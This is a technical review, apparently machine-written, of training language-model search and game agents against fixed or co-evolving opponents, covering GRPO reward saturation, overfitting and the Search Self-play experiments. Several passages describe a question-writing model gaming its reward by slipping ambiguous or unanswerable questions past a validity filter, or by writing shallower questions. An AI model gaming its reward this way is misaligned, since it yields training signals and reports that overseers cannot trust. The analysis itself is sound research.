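# Training language-model agents against fixed opponents or co-evolving ones: reward saturation, overfitting and held-out performance

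## How training on unchanging tasks can run out of signal

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, or makes a move in a game, then reads the result before continuing. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

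In fixed-opponent training, the source of the agent's challenges stays the same throughout the run. In co-evolving training, that source also learns, so it and the agent change in response to each other. Co-evolving training usually uses self-play, in which one model, or copies of it, takes both sides of a game. Often one side, the proposer, writes tasks and the other, the solver, attempts them.

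Here, "opponent" includes datasets and task generators as well as game players. A static dataset is a fixed opponent because its questions do not get harder, or shift towards the agent's weak points, as the agent improves. A frozen task generator (a model that writes tasks but no longer learns) may never repeat a question, but all its questions come from the same distribution. A fixed game player is slightly different because the agent's moves affect which positions come up. The player's strategy never changes, though, so an agent that finds a weakness in it can keep exploiting it.

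### One round of training

Suppose the task is a question with a known answer. The model writes an attempt, which may include several searches and ends with an answer. An automatic check compares that answer with the known one and returns a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For code, the check might be a set of tests, and for a game, it is the result.

The next step is to update the model, which works by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing actions. The update raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if the attempt earned more reward than expected, and lowers it if the attempt earned less. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far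 the current model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes such a set-up, with the frozen copy taken before training began.

"More than expected" needs a yardstick. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one: the model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation. In its simplest form the advantage of attempt *i*, meaning the weight the update gives it, is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

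$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

*G* is the number of attempts. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used this form to train search agents, with *G* = 5 and β = 0.01. If three of the five attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.6, so each right attempt gets +0.4 and each wrong one gets −0.6.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much a mixed group counts, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows. Without this division, a group with *k* right attempts out of *G* has a weight of *k*(*G* − *k*)/*G*², which is 0.24 for three right out of five and 0.16 for four. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows that gap. When all five attempts are right, neither version gives any training signal.

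### Five attempts at one task

That zero is the root of the trouble. When all five attempts succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. When all five fail, every advantage is 0 − 0. If the solver's solve rate on a task is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of drawing such an uninformative group is

$$p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

| Solve rate | All five right | All five wrong | Uninformative groups |
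|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 59% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 59% | under 0.01% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95% | under 0.01% | 95% |

The informative-task share is the share of tasks whose attempts receive differing rewards. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the solve rate and *G* is the number of attempts per task. The share peaks at a solve rate of one half. With five attempts per task, a solver that succeeds 90% of the time on every task learns from about two tasks in five.

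Real tasks differ in difficulty, which can only increase the share of groups that carry no signal. If half the tasks have a solve rate of 1.0 and half a rate of 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but 66% of groups are all correct instead of 59%. In the extreme case, the solver always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, so the average reward is 0.9 and no group carries any signal. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, proved the general result using Jensen's inequality. The share of uninformative groups is a convex function of the solve rate, so its average over mixed tasks is never below its value at the average solve rate. The same argument holds for all-correct groups alone. An average reward of 0.9 therefore gives only a lower bound on the share of groups without signal.

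The formula that assumes equally difficult problems can greatly underestimate the share of uninformative groups. Nie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and measured its solve rate on each problem. With two attempts per problem, 90% of groups were uninformative, compared with the formula's prediction of 56%. In a run with four attempts, 69% were uninformative, but most of those groups contained only wrong answers, so the problems were more often too hard than too easy. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a longer run on competition mathematics, with 16,882 training steps and eight attempts per problem. The uninformative share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run.

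Missing contrast does seem to stop learning, because restoring it restores learning. After 200 steps with four attempts per problem, the model of Nie and colleagues had improved only from 25.5% to 28.4% on the test set. With eight attempts it reached 81.7%, but eight attempts also use more computation. To avoid that difference, Nie and colleagues also tried keeping four attempts and replacing the group mean with a fixed reference of one half, so that even groups with uniform rewards affected training, and the model reached 73.8%.

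Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained only on problems that a model had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO still raised the average score on eight benchmarks slightly, from 28.15 to 28.93 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.76 to 38.74 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Such gains are possible because a problem with a true solve rate of 0.95 will be solved eight times out of eight about two times in three, and the next set of attempts may well include a failure. When the researchers had the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group, the scores rose further, to 31.53 and 41.22.

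### Saturated reward, stalled learning, falling scores

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Reward saturation means that the average reward on the training tasks nears its maximum and stops providing much information. Stalled learning means that results on held-out tasks, which are never used in training, stop improving. A fall means that held-out results get worse as training continues. Stalls and falls can both be signs of overfitting, in which the agent gets better at its training tasks in ways that don't improve its performance on other tasks, or that reduce it.

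The three outcomes come apart in experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single algebra problem, copied over and over. Training accuracy saturated before step 100. Test scores went on rising, by a further 3.4% on average between step 100 and step 1,540. So a saturated reward need not mean a stall. Part of the reason may be plain arithmetic: each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts each, and at a solve rate of 0.99 about ten of those 128 groups would still contain a failure. (The researchers also caution that a good part of such gains can come from the model learning to format its answers properly.)

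By contrast, when the same model was trained on 1,209 problems, its test scores stopped improving around step 1,000 and began to drop, even though its training accuracy had still not saturated after 2,000 steps. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that validation accuracy stayed near 72% from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth, while success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, still short of saturation.

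Vanishing signal explains well enough why scores stop rising, but not why they fall. If every advantage is zero, the reward does not change the model, so its scores should stay the same. In a group with uniform rewards, only the drift penalty still acts on the model. It pulls the model back towards its starting point and could in principle undo some of the gains from training. But the model would then begin to fail at training tasks again, and the signal would return. When held-out scores rise and then fall, as they did when Lu and colleagues trained a search agent against a frozen question writer, something else is probably pushing the model in a harmful direction, and that needs a separate explanation.

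### What might push held-out scores down

The following explanations are hypotheses. Each has some supporting evidence, mostly from mathematics problems rather than agent tasks, but none of it isolates the cause of a rise and fall in a saturated run.

Bad tasks may be one cause. The training signal comes from groups of attempts with mixed results. As the solver masters the sound questions, more of these groups come from questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key. In an invented example, 2% of tasks have a wrong key that the solver matches half the time. Early on, when the solver also gets sound tasks right half the time, bad tasks make up 2% of the mixed groups. Once its solve rate on sound tasks reaches 0.99, bad tasks make up 28%.

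Wrong answer keys do damage when there are many of them. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a model trained only on wrong keys ended 8–10% below the same model trained on clean data. Random keys pushed it below its own starting point. Those datasets had only bad keys, though, rather than a few left over, and with 10% bad keys the loss was only 1.5%. A slightly wrong key also didn't prevent good results for Wang and colleagues, whose single algebra problem had a key of 12.8 where the answer rounds to 12.7.

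Another possibility is that the solver picks up habits that suit only one source of tasks. A question writer that always hides its clues in the same way rewards one style of search, which may not suit questions that people write. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), which raises puzzle difficulty by rule, offers indirect support. Increasing the number of puzzle kinds in training from one to 256 steadily improved results on 50 kinds the model had not seen. Since a single kind can supply endless new problems, the improvement came from variety rather than volume. This shows that a narrow source limits what carries over to other tasks, but not that performance gets worse the longer a solver trains on one source. Forgetting is a plausible cause of such a decline. *RLoop* (2025) tracked which problems a model could solve during training and found that it lost old ones as it gained new ones,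 with losses eventually matching or exceeding gains.

The last candidate is lost variety of behaviour. The usual measure is policy entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of next token:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability of token *a*. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training tends to lower entropy. A competent model's successes consist mostly of choices that were already likely, and rewarding those choices makes them likelier still, so the model tries alternatives less often. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent's run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

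Lost variety can lower some held-out measures without affecting others. In the run of Chen and colleagues, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks barely changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues report a more suggestive but mixed result. In one variant, they gave every attempt in an all-correct group the same positive weight, which reinforces what the model already does and adds no new information. The larger model's score fell from 35.76 to 32.90, below its starting score. With a slightly larger weight, it matched its starting score, and the smaller model improved with both weights.

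It is unclear whether low entropy itself causes the harm. Petrenko and colleagues found that runs with higher entropy during training tended to end with better test accuracy, including on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other work in which researchers deliberately lowered entropy and performance improved. For now, it is safer to treat falling entropy as a warning sign than as a cause.

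### When the source of tasks learns too

Co-evolving training attacks the problem at its source, by making the tasks harder as the solver improves. Lu and colleagues write the aim as a min-max objective:

$$\min_{u}\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}[r]$$

The solver *v* is trained to maximize the expected reward *r*, and the proposer *u* is trained to minimize it. In practice, the solver attempts each question several times, and the proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate. The proposer earns 0.2 for a question the solver gets right four times in five, and 0.8 for one it gets right once in five.

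This reward has two weaknesses. A question with no correct answer earns the proposer a perfect score, so the method needs a validity filter to keep faulty tasks out of training. The reward also keeps growing as the solve rate falls towards zero, although the solver learns most when it succeeds about half the time. If the tasks are too hard, every attempt in a group fails, and the group carries as little signal as one in which every attempt succeeds.

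Such a contest would settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each move a third of the time. An agent that trains only against a player who always picks rock learns to pick paper every time. It gets a perfect reward in training but loses every round to an opponent who always picks scissors.

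A learning opponent would exploit that habit, but learning on both sides does not guarantee that play converges. If two rock-paper-scissors players each keep switching to the best reply to the other's last move, they will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever approaching the equilibrium.

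## Web search agents: a frozen question writer against a learning one

Search Self-play, a method Lu and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, gives one language model two roles. As proposer, the model receives an answer and writes a question that leads to it, which the same model, as solver, must then answer using a search tool. The researchers also ran versions in which only one role learned, so their results allow a direct comparison of fixed-opponent and co-evolving training.

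The search tool covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. It returns three passages per query, and an attempt may include up to ten rounds of searching.

### Working backwards from an answer

The proposer starts from an answer, so every question comes with an answer key. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 answers, without their questions, from public training sets, including those of Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, two of the benchmarks on which they later tested the model. The proposer's prompt contains one answer, the number of searches the question should require, and an instruction to build a chain of facts backwards from the answer.

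In one published example, the answer is Castle Drogo and the required number of searches is three. The proposer looked up the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, then his work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, then the garden they made at Hestercombe House. The resulting question was which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver needed only two searches, one for the architect and one for the castle.

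A training step runs as follows:

1. The proposer receives 256 answers and writes one question for each, searching as it goes.
2. A validity filter removes faulty questions. Valid questions from earlier steps fill the gaps.
3. The solver attempts each question five times. An attempt earns 1 if a language-model judge finds that its answer means the same as the key, and 0 otherwise.
4. For each question, the proposer earns one minus the solve rate.
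5. Both sets of attempts update the same model, the solver's through GRPO and the proposer's through REINFORCE.

REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, raises the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt in proportion to the reward. It doesn't need a group of attempts, so the proposer can write a single question per answer. An invalid question gets zero reward and leaves the model unchanged.

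Using GRPO for both roles raised the final average from 49.5 to 50.9, but increased the time to generate each step's attempts from 83 seconds to 504.

### A filter built from the proposer's own documents

The validity filter keeps the proposer from winning with unanswerable questions. Simple rules first discard questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. In the main check, a model without a search tool tries to answer the question using every passage the proposer found while writing it. If its answer matches the key, the question enters training. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents placed in its prompt.

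In the algorithm Lu and colleagues describe, the learning model also does the filtering. In their experiments, however, a separate and much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did the filtering by default to make sampling more efficient. The training therefore needs no human labels, but it does draw on a stronger model's judgement.

The proposer can still get a badly specified question past the filter. Suppose it generates the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" from biographies of five people. The filter model can answer it because it is given only those five biographies. The solver has to search all of Wikipedia and cannot answer it, so the proposer earns a high reward. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in irrelevant passages from other questions in the same batch. If one of these concerns somebody born earlier, the filter model gives a different answer and the question fails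 the filter.

This remedy works less well against other kinds of ambiguity. In another example from Lu and colleagues, the question was "Temptations singer" and the answer was Otis Williams. The group has had many singers, and one solver attempt ended with David Ruffin while another ended with Otis Williams. Irrelevant passages mixed in at random from other questions will rarely mention a second member of the Temptations, so a question like this could still pass.

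Lu and colleagues measured the filter's effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, with different versions of the filter. They tested on three single-hop benchmarks, whose questions mostly require one fact, and four multi-hop benchmarks, whose questions require combining facts from several pages. The last column is the average over all seven benchmarks, calculated from the other two columns.

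| Filter | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| No irrelevant passages | 58.5 | 38.2 | 46.9 |
| One irrelevant passage | 58.5 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| Four irrelevant passages | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |
| Seven irrelevant passages | 57.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

Without the document check, co-evolving training barely improves on the untrained model's 41.5. Too many irrelevant passages also hurt performance, which Lu and colleagues attribute to confusion during the check. They used four passages in their main experiments because that setting scored best on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, so the headline figure of 49.5 is probably somewhat too high.

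### Freezing one side

For the fixed-opponent comparison, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways. Solver-only training keeps the question writer fixed, proposer-only training trains the model to write questions for a fixed solver, and the full method trains both roles. The table shows results for two individual benchmarks, single-hop NQ and multi-hop 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), along with the averages.

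| Training | NQ | 2Wiki | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 45.2 | 32.6 | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 52.4 | 28.8 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Both | 54.8 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

When only the solver was trained, its training reward climbed quickly and levelled off near 0.9. Its scores on NQ and 2Wiki rose at first and then fell. Lu and colleagues conclude that the solver mastered a static set of tasks and began to overfit.

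When both roles learned, the solver's reward also rose at first, but later dipped slightly while scores on the two benchmarks kept improving. Lu and colleagues take the dip as evidence that the proposer had learned to write harder questions. Other measurements fit that account. DeepSeek-V3.2, a separate language model, rated the questions' difficulty on a five-point scale, and its ratings rose during training. The topics stayed balanced, and both roles searched more often over time.

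A dip in reward could also mean that the filter was letting through ambiguous questions more often, since the proposer is rewarded for those too. Test scores rose steadily, so bad questions were probably a minority, but that minority could still have been growing.

The reward in the solver-only run also had not fully saturated. At an average reward of 0.9, up to 41% of groups can still provide a training signal. The solver was still learning from those groups, but what it learned evidently did not help on NQ or 2Wiki.

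### When old questions pile up

Two further experiments show what happens when the supply of new questions dries up while both roles are still supposed to be learning.

The first concerns the gaps the filter leaves in each batch. These gaps are large, because almost no questions pass at the start of training and about half pass by the end. Lu and colleagues compared four ways of filling them. This time they used Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a version of the model without instruction tuning, which scored 22.3 before training.

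| How the batch is filled | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Dummy problems with no learning value | 41.4 |
| New questions, written until the batch is full | 42.4 |
| Old valid questions, kept without limit | 44.4 |
| Old valid questions, with the pool cleared every ten steps | 48.7 |

Clearing the question pool every ten steps added 4.3 points compared with keeping every question. Lu and colleagues explain that with unlimited reuse, the solver trains on the same questions too many times and overfits to them. This also hurts the proposer, because its reward shrinks as the solver learns to answer its old questions.

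Staleness can't be the whole explanation, though, because writing only new questions scored 42.4, below even unlimited reuse. Lu and colleagues suggest that a solver learns more thoroughly from a question it attempts several times, so it may be best to reuse questions briefly and then drop them.

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of −0.1 for invalid questions instead of the usual zero. The proposer almost stopped producing valid questions. Its average reward drifted towards −0.1, and its output became steadily more random. Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose because the solver kept practising on a small pool of old questions that was no longer growing.

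Lu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the penalty pushes the model away from its current behaviour, making its output more random and therefore less likely to be valid. Rough arithmetic shows how such a small penalty could do this. Suppose 8% of questions pass the filter and each earns 0.5. Averaged over all questions, the valid ones contribute +0.04 and the invalid ones −0.09. Lu and colleagues write the REINFORCE update without subtracting an average reward, so it mostly pushes the model away from whatever it has just written, without indicating a better alternative.

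This run kept old questions in the pool without limit. Clearing the pool would have removed the stale questions that made the solver appear to improve, though it would not have repaired the proposer. Lu and colleagues say that the solver failed to generalize, but they give no benchmark scores for this run. The solver's rising reward was misleading because the curve can look the same whether a solver is drilling on old questions or gaining real skill.

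### What else could explain the gap

The full method beat solver-only training by 5.3 points. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to co-evolution, in which the questions get harder as the solver improves, but the two runs also differ in other ways.

One is the amount of practice. Both roles share the same weights, so in the full method the tested model learns from the proposer's searches as well as the solver's. (Lu and colleagues don't explain how they held one role fixed while the other learned, though keeping a frozen copy of the model would be the obvious way.) Proposer-only training shows how much the extra practice might help. It raised NQ from 44.2 to 52.4, most of the way to the full method's 54.8, even though the model had not been trained to answer questions. Lu and colleagues attribute this gain to general skill in using the search tool.

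Across the three single-hop benchmarks, proposer-only training gained 9.1 points and the full method gained 11.8, so search practice could account for much of the full method's lead over solver-only training on single-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, proposer-only training lost 6.5 points, while the full method gained 5.1. The proposer-only model's score on Bamboogle, a small set of hard multi-hop questions, dropped from 51.2 to 32.0. Practice at writing questions therefore cannot by itself explain the multi-hop gains, although it might still help when combined with practice at answering.

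Co-evolution doesn't guarantee those multi-hop gains either. In one variant, Lu and colleagues trained both roles with REINFORCE, using a single attempt per question. This variant averaged 42.0, with about 59 on single-hop benchmarks and 29 on multi-hop ones. Both scores are nearly the same as with proposer-only training, and the average is lower than with solver-only training. The multi-hop gain seems to depend on how the solver learns as well as on which questions it sees.

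Some of the gap between the two runs might also come from a shortage of fresh questions. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the method and found that only 8.3% of early questions passed the filter. In a separate test, 13.9% of the questions from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed. A proposer that learns improves on these rates, but a frozen one would keep supplying only 21 to 36 valid new questions per batch of 256. If the solver-only run filled its gaps with old questions, as the main runs did, its solver trained mostly on repeats throughout. A frozen proposer that wrote valid questions more reliably might have done better.

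Wu and colleagues ran a relevant test, although they designed it to measure how useful each proposer's questions are. They had several models write questions for the same 10,000 starting points, filtered the results, and trained a new solver on each fixed set, so no proposer learned during this training. Questions from a model that had been through Search Self-play produced a better solver on HotpotQA than questions from the same model before self-play. A learned proposer can therefore be useful even when it no longer adapts to the solver. However, 11,077 questions remained after filtering from the model with self-play and only 4,458 from the one without, so the better result may partly reflect the larger number of questions.

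Lu and colleagues do not report two controls that would help separate these explanations. The first would train the solver on questions from a frozen proposer while the same model also practised writing questions, which would equalize the search practice. The second would use a fixed but well-trained proposer that supplied as many valid questions as the learning one.

### Repeated runs and early stopping

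Lu and colleagues report a single score for each kind of training and mention no repeated runs. Each benchmark score also rests on 500 questions, or 125 for Bamboogle, so it carries a sampling error of a few points. Wu and colleagues repeated some runs with a different model, Qwen3-8B, and the average score of Search Self-play had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across those runs. If runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct vary as little, chance differences between runs could not explain a gap of 5.3 points.

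The compute required may be one reason repeated training runs are rare. Wu and colleagues needed about 552 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model once with their extended version of the method.

It is also unclear which point in training the scores come from. Runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, and Lu and colleagues don't say how they chose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to score. In solver-only training, the 2Wiki score rose before it fell, yet the table gives 32.6, slightly below the untrained model's 32.8. That can't be the run's best 2Wiki score, and it may come from the last checkpoint.

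If so, stopping solver-only training early would have narrowed the gap on NQ and 2Wiki. We don't know how much it would have narrowed the overall gap, because Lu and colleagues plot scores over time for only those two benchmarks. To close the overall gap completely, the solver-only model would have needed to average 49.5 at some point in the run. That seems unlikely, because it would have had to gain eight points over the untrained model and then lose more than five of them.

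Early stopping also requires a way to tell when to stop. The in-training reward can't show this, because it stays high while test scores fall. Developers would need to track performance on a separate set of reliable questions, and Search Self-play is meant to reduce the need for such questions. But a small set would be enough, so early stopping is a practical alternative to co-evolution, and the comparison does not test it.

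### Replications

Wu and colleagues, who work at a different company, reran Search Self-play on nine models. They used a different language model to judge the answers, so the gains are easier to compare than the scores.

| Model | Lu and colleagues | Gain | Wu and colleagues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | not tested | – | 35.1 → 34.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 → 48.7 | +26.4 | 21.7 → 44.9 | +23.2 |
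| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 → 49.5 | +8.0 | 39.4 → 47.1 | +7.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 → 46.3 | +9.6 | 35.6 → 44.5 | +8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 → 56.3 | +3.8 | 50.9 → 54.9 | +4.0 |
| ZeroSearch-7B | 43.6 → 45.9 | +2.3 | 42.7 → 45.2 | +2.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 → 55.7 | +1.8 | 52.5 → 54.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 → 56.9 | +2.1 | 52.3 → 54.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 → 58.5 | +3.4 | 52.4 → 55.2 | +2.8 |

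The two sets of gains agree closely, so the improvement over untrained models looks solid. The base model gained the most, 26 points, but 19 of those points only brought it to where the instruction-tuned model started, and it still finished just behind that model.

The smallest model is the exception. It improved on all three single-hop benchmarks but got worse on all four multi-hop ones, with MuSiQue falling from 12.8 to 6.8. The 7-billion-parameter model had shown the same pattern when only the proposer was trained, but here both roles were learning. The 14-billion-parameter model's gain depends on the scoring method. When Wu and colleagues counted only exact matches to the answer key, its score fell from 41.5 to 38.9.

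Some answers in the original list come from the training sets of NQ and HotpotQA, which could favour the method on those benchmarks. A control run by Wu and colleagues sheds some light on this. Their extended version of the method takes its answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To test whether those answers alone made training easier, they gave them to ordinary Search Self-play and left the rest of the method unchanged. The average fell by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.7 for Search-R1-7B, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on answers from the NQ and HotpotQA training sets.

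Wu and colleagues' extended version gives the proposer a chain of linked facts and gives the solver partial credit for finding some of them. Here, too, the solver's reward rose and then declined late in training, while held-out scores kept improving. Wu and colleagues suggest that the questions were getting harder, but add that noise in the training could have contributed.

None of these runs repeats the solver-only or proposer-only comparison, so the 5.3-point gap rests on the original experiment alone. Two other papers tested a frozen proposer. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) describes limited gains for search agents, with some multi-hop scores falling, but questions from a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Base still raised the solver's average over seven benchmarks by 11.9 points, to 33.7. In mathematics, *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*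 (2025) reports that freezing the proposer lowered the solver's scores across models and benchmarks. Both papers support the claim that a learning proposer is better, but the 11.9-point gain shows that a frozen one can still improve a weak solver substantially.

### Harder questions and deeper searches

Later work has mostly assumed co-evolution and tried to improve what the proposer learns to write. *Dr. Zero* (2026), for example, drops the prepared list of answers and has the proposer find both question and answer by searching. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it scored higher than Search Self-play on the 3-billion-parameter model (40.9 against 34.7) and lower on the 7-billion-parameter one (45.1 against 47.1).

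Several of these projects changed the proposer's reward. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*, argue that the original reward favors unsolvable questions too much and makes training unstable. Their proposer receives a reward of 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate, and a penalty when all attempts succeed or all fail. The reward peaks when half the attempts succeed. A question solved once in five attempts earns 0.64 under this rule, compared with 0.8 under the original, and a question solved twice earns 0.96, compared with 0.6.

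Fu and colleagues also had the solver store written lessons from its failures and look them up. Their complete system averaged 56.2 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 53.9 for Search Self-play. Removing the new reward lowered the score to 54.0. Their proposer kept producing more usable questions as training went on, despite the penalty, so negative rewards don't always cause the collapse that Lu and colleagues saw. This may be because the penalty depends on how the solver does, not on whether a question is malformed.

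A moderate solve rate still doesn't show that a question requires much searching. In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 questions that an untrained 9-billion-parameter model wrote under an ordinary self-play prompt. A separate language model judged that only 24.2% required combining several documents, while 47.1% appeared to but could be answered with a single lookup, and 28.7% were invalid.

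Tan and colleagues then tracked question depth during training, measured as the fewest different searches in any successful attempt. When they rewarded the proposer for questions the solver answered about half the time, depth rose at first but later settled at two or three searches. That reward did not require the proposer to keep its questions deep as the solver improved. When they rewarded depth directly, depth stayed between eight and ten searches.

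Even the version with shallow questions raised the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult browsing questions, from 30.1 to 45.2. Adding the depth reward raised it to 52.9. The score reached 60.2 after two further changes, a prompt that makes the proposer lay out its chain of evidence first and a penalty for opening too many documents. A learning proposer can therefore keep the solver's reward from saturating while writing questions that require less and less searching, and developers who watch only the solve rate would not notice.

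## Board and card games: training against one expert player

In a board or card game, the agent's opponent is another player, whereas a search agent's opponent is whatever writes its questions. An agent that beats one player may have learned the game, or it may have learned only to exploit that player's habits. Researchers measured this difference years before they began training language models on games.

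### Swapping partners between runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds, with both agents in a pair learning at the same time. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then mixed the pairs. Player 1 from each run played 100 episodes with player 2 from every run. The proportional loss from an unfamiliar partner is

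$$R = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

where D̄ is the average score of pairs that trained together and Ō is the average score of pairs from different runs.

In their game of laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, and a pair's score is the sum of both agents' points. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44, while mixed pairs, whose agents had not trained together, scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The map, rules and training method were the same for both kinds of pair, so the gap must come from playing with an unfamiliar partner. On the largest map, where agents see a smaller part of their surroundings, the loss was 71.7%. In two other games, collecting apples and reaching a destination, the loss was at most 2.2%, presumably because those games need little coordination.

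Both agents were learning in these runs, so training against a learning opponent does not by itself prevent overfitting to that opponent. A low joint score in laser tag could come from better dodging as well as worse aim, so the loss measures dependence on a partner rather than skill. The test also requires several complete training runs, and none of the language-model experiments below includes it.

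### Training against a mixture of past opponents

Rock-paper-scissors players who keep answering each other's latest move go round in circles because each change discards whatever worked against earlier opponents.

The double oracle algorithm breaks the cycle by keeping old strategies in a pool. If the pool starts with only rock, the best reply is paper, which joins the pool. If players could choose only rock or paper, both would choose paper, so the next best reply is scissors. The pool now holds all three moves. Its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the search ends because no reply beats that mixture.

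Most games have too many strategies to list, so Lanctot and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find approximate best replies. In each round, a new agent trains against opponents drawn from a mixture of the other side's pool. The researchers then play the pool members against each other, record the payoffs and calculate a new mixture. The mixture stays the same while a new agent trains, so each round is fixed-opponent training against many opponents instead of one.

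Several familiar methods differ only in how they weight the pool. Training only against the most recent finished opponent leads to the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Equal weights on all past opponents give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

A faster, parallel version of the method cut the loss from swapping partners in laser tag from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. Agents scored slightly lower with their familiar partners, 28.20 instead of 30.44 on the smallest map. Ten levels of agents were hardly better than five, which cut the loss on the largest map to 15.6%.

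Lanctot and colleagues also gave every strategy in the pool a minimum probability. An agent that trains only against equilibrium play gets no practice in positions that equilibrium play never reaches.

The idea carries over to strategies that language models write as computer code. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) keeps one pool of programs that solve optimization problems and another of programs that generate them. A language model writes new programs for each pool to counter a mixture of those in the other. This worked better than training on a static set of problems, including on kinds of problem outside the training distribution. The same loop can produce environments, such as mazes or driving scenes, and the programs that navigate them. These loops improve the code without changing the language model's weights, so the results provide little evidence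 about how reinforcement learning affects a model.

### Noughts and crosses against a tree search

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did train the model itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO. In one version the model played both sides. In the other it always faced the same Monte Carlo tree search, a program that rates possible moves by simulating games from the current position. More simulations make the program stronger, and this one used 100.

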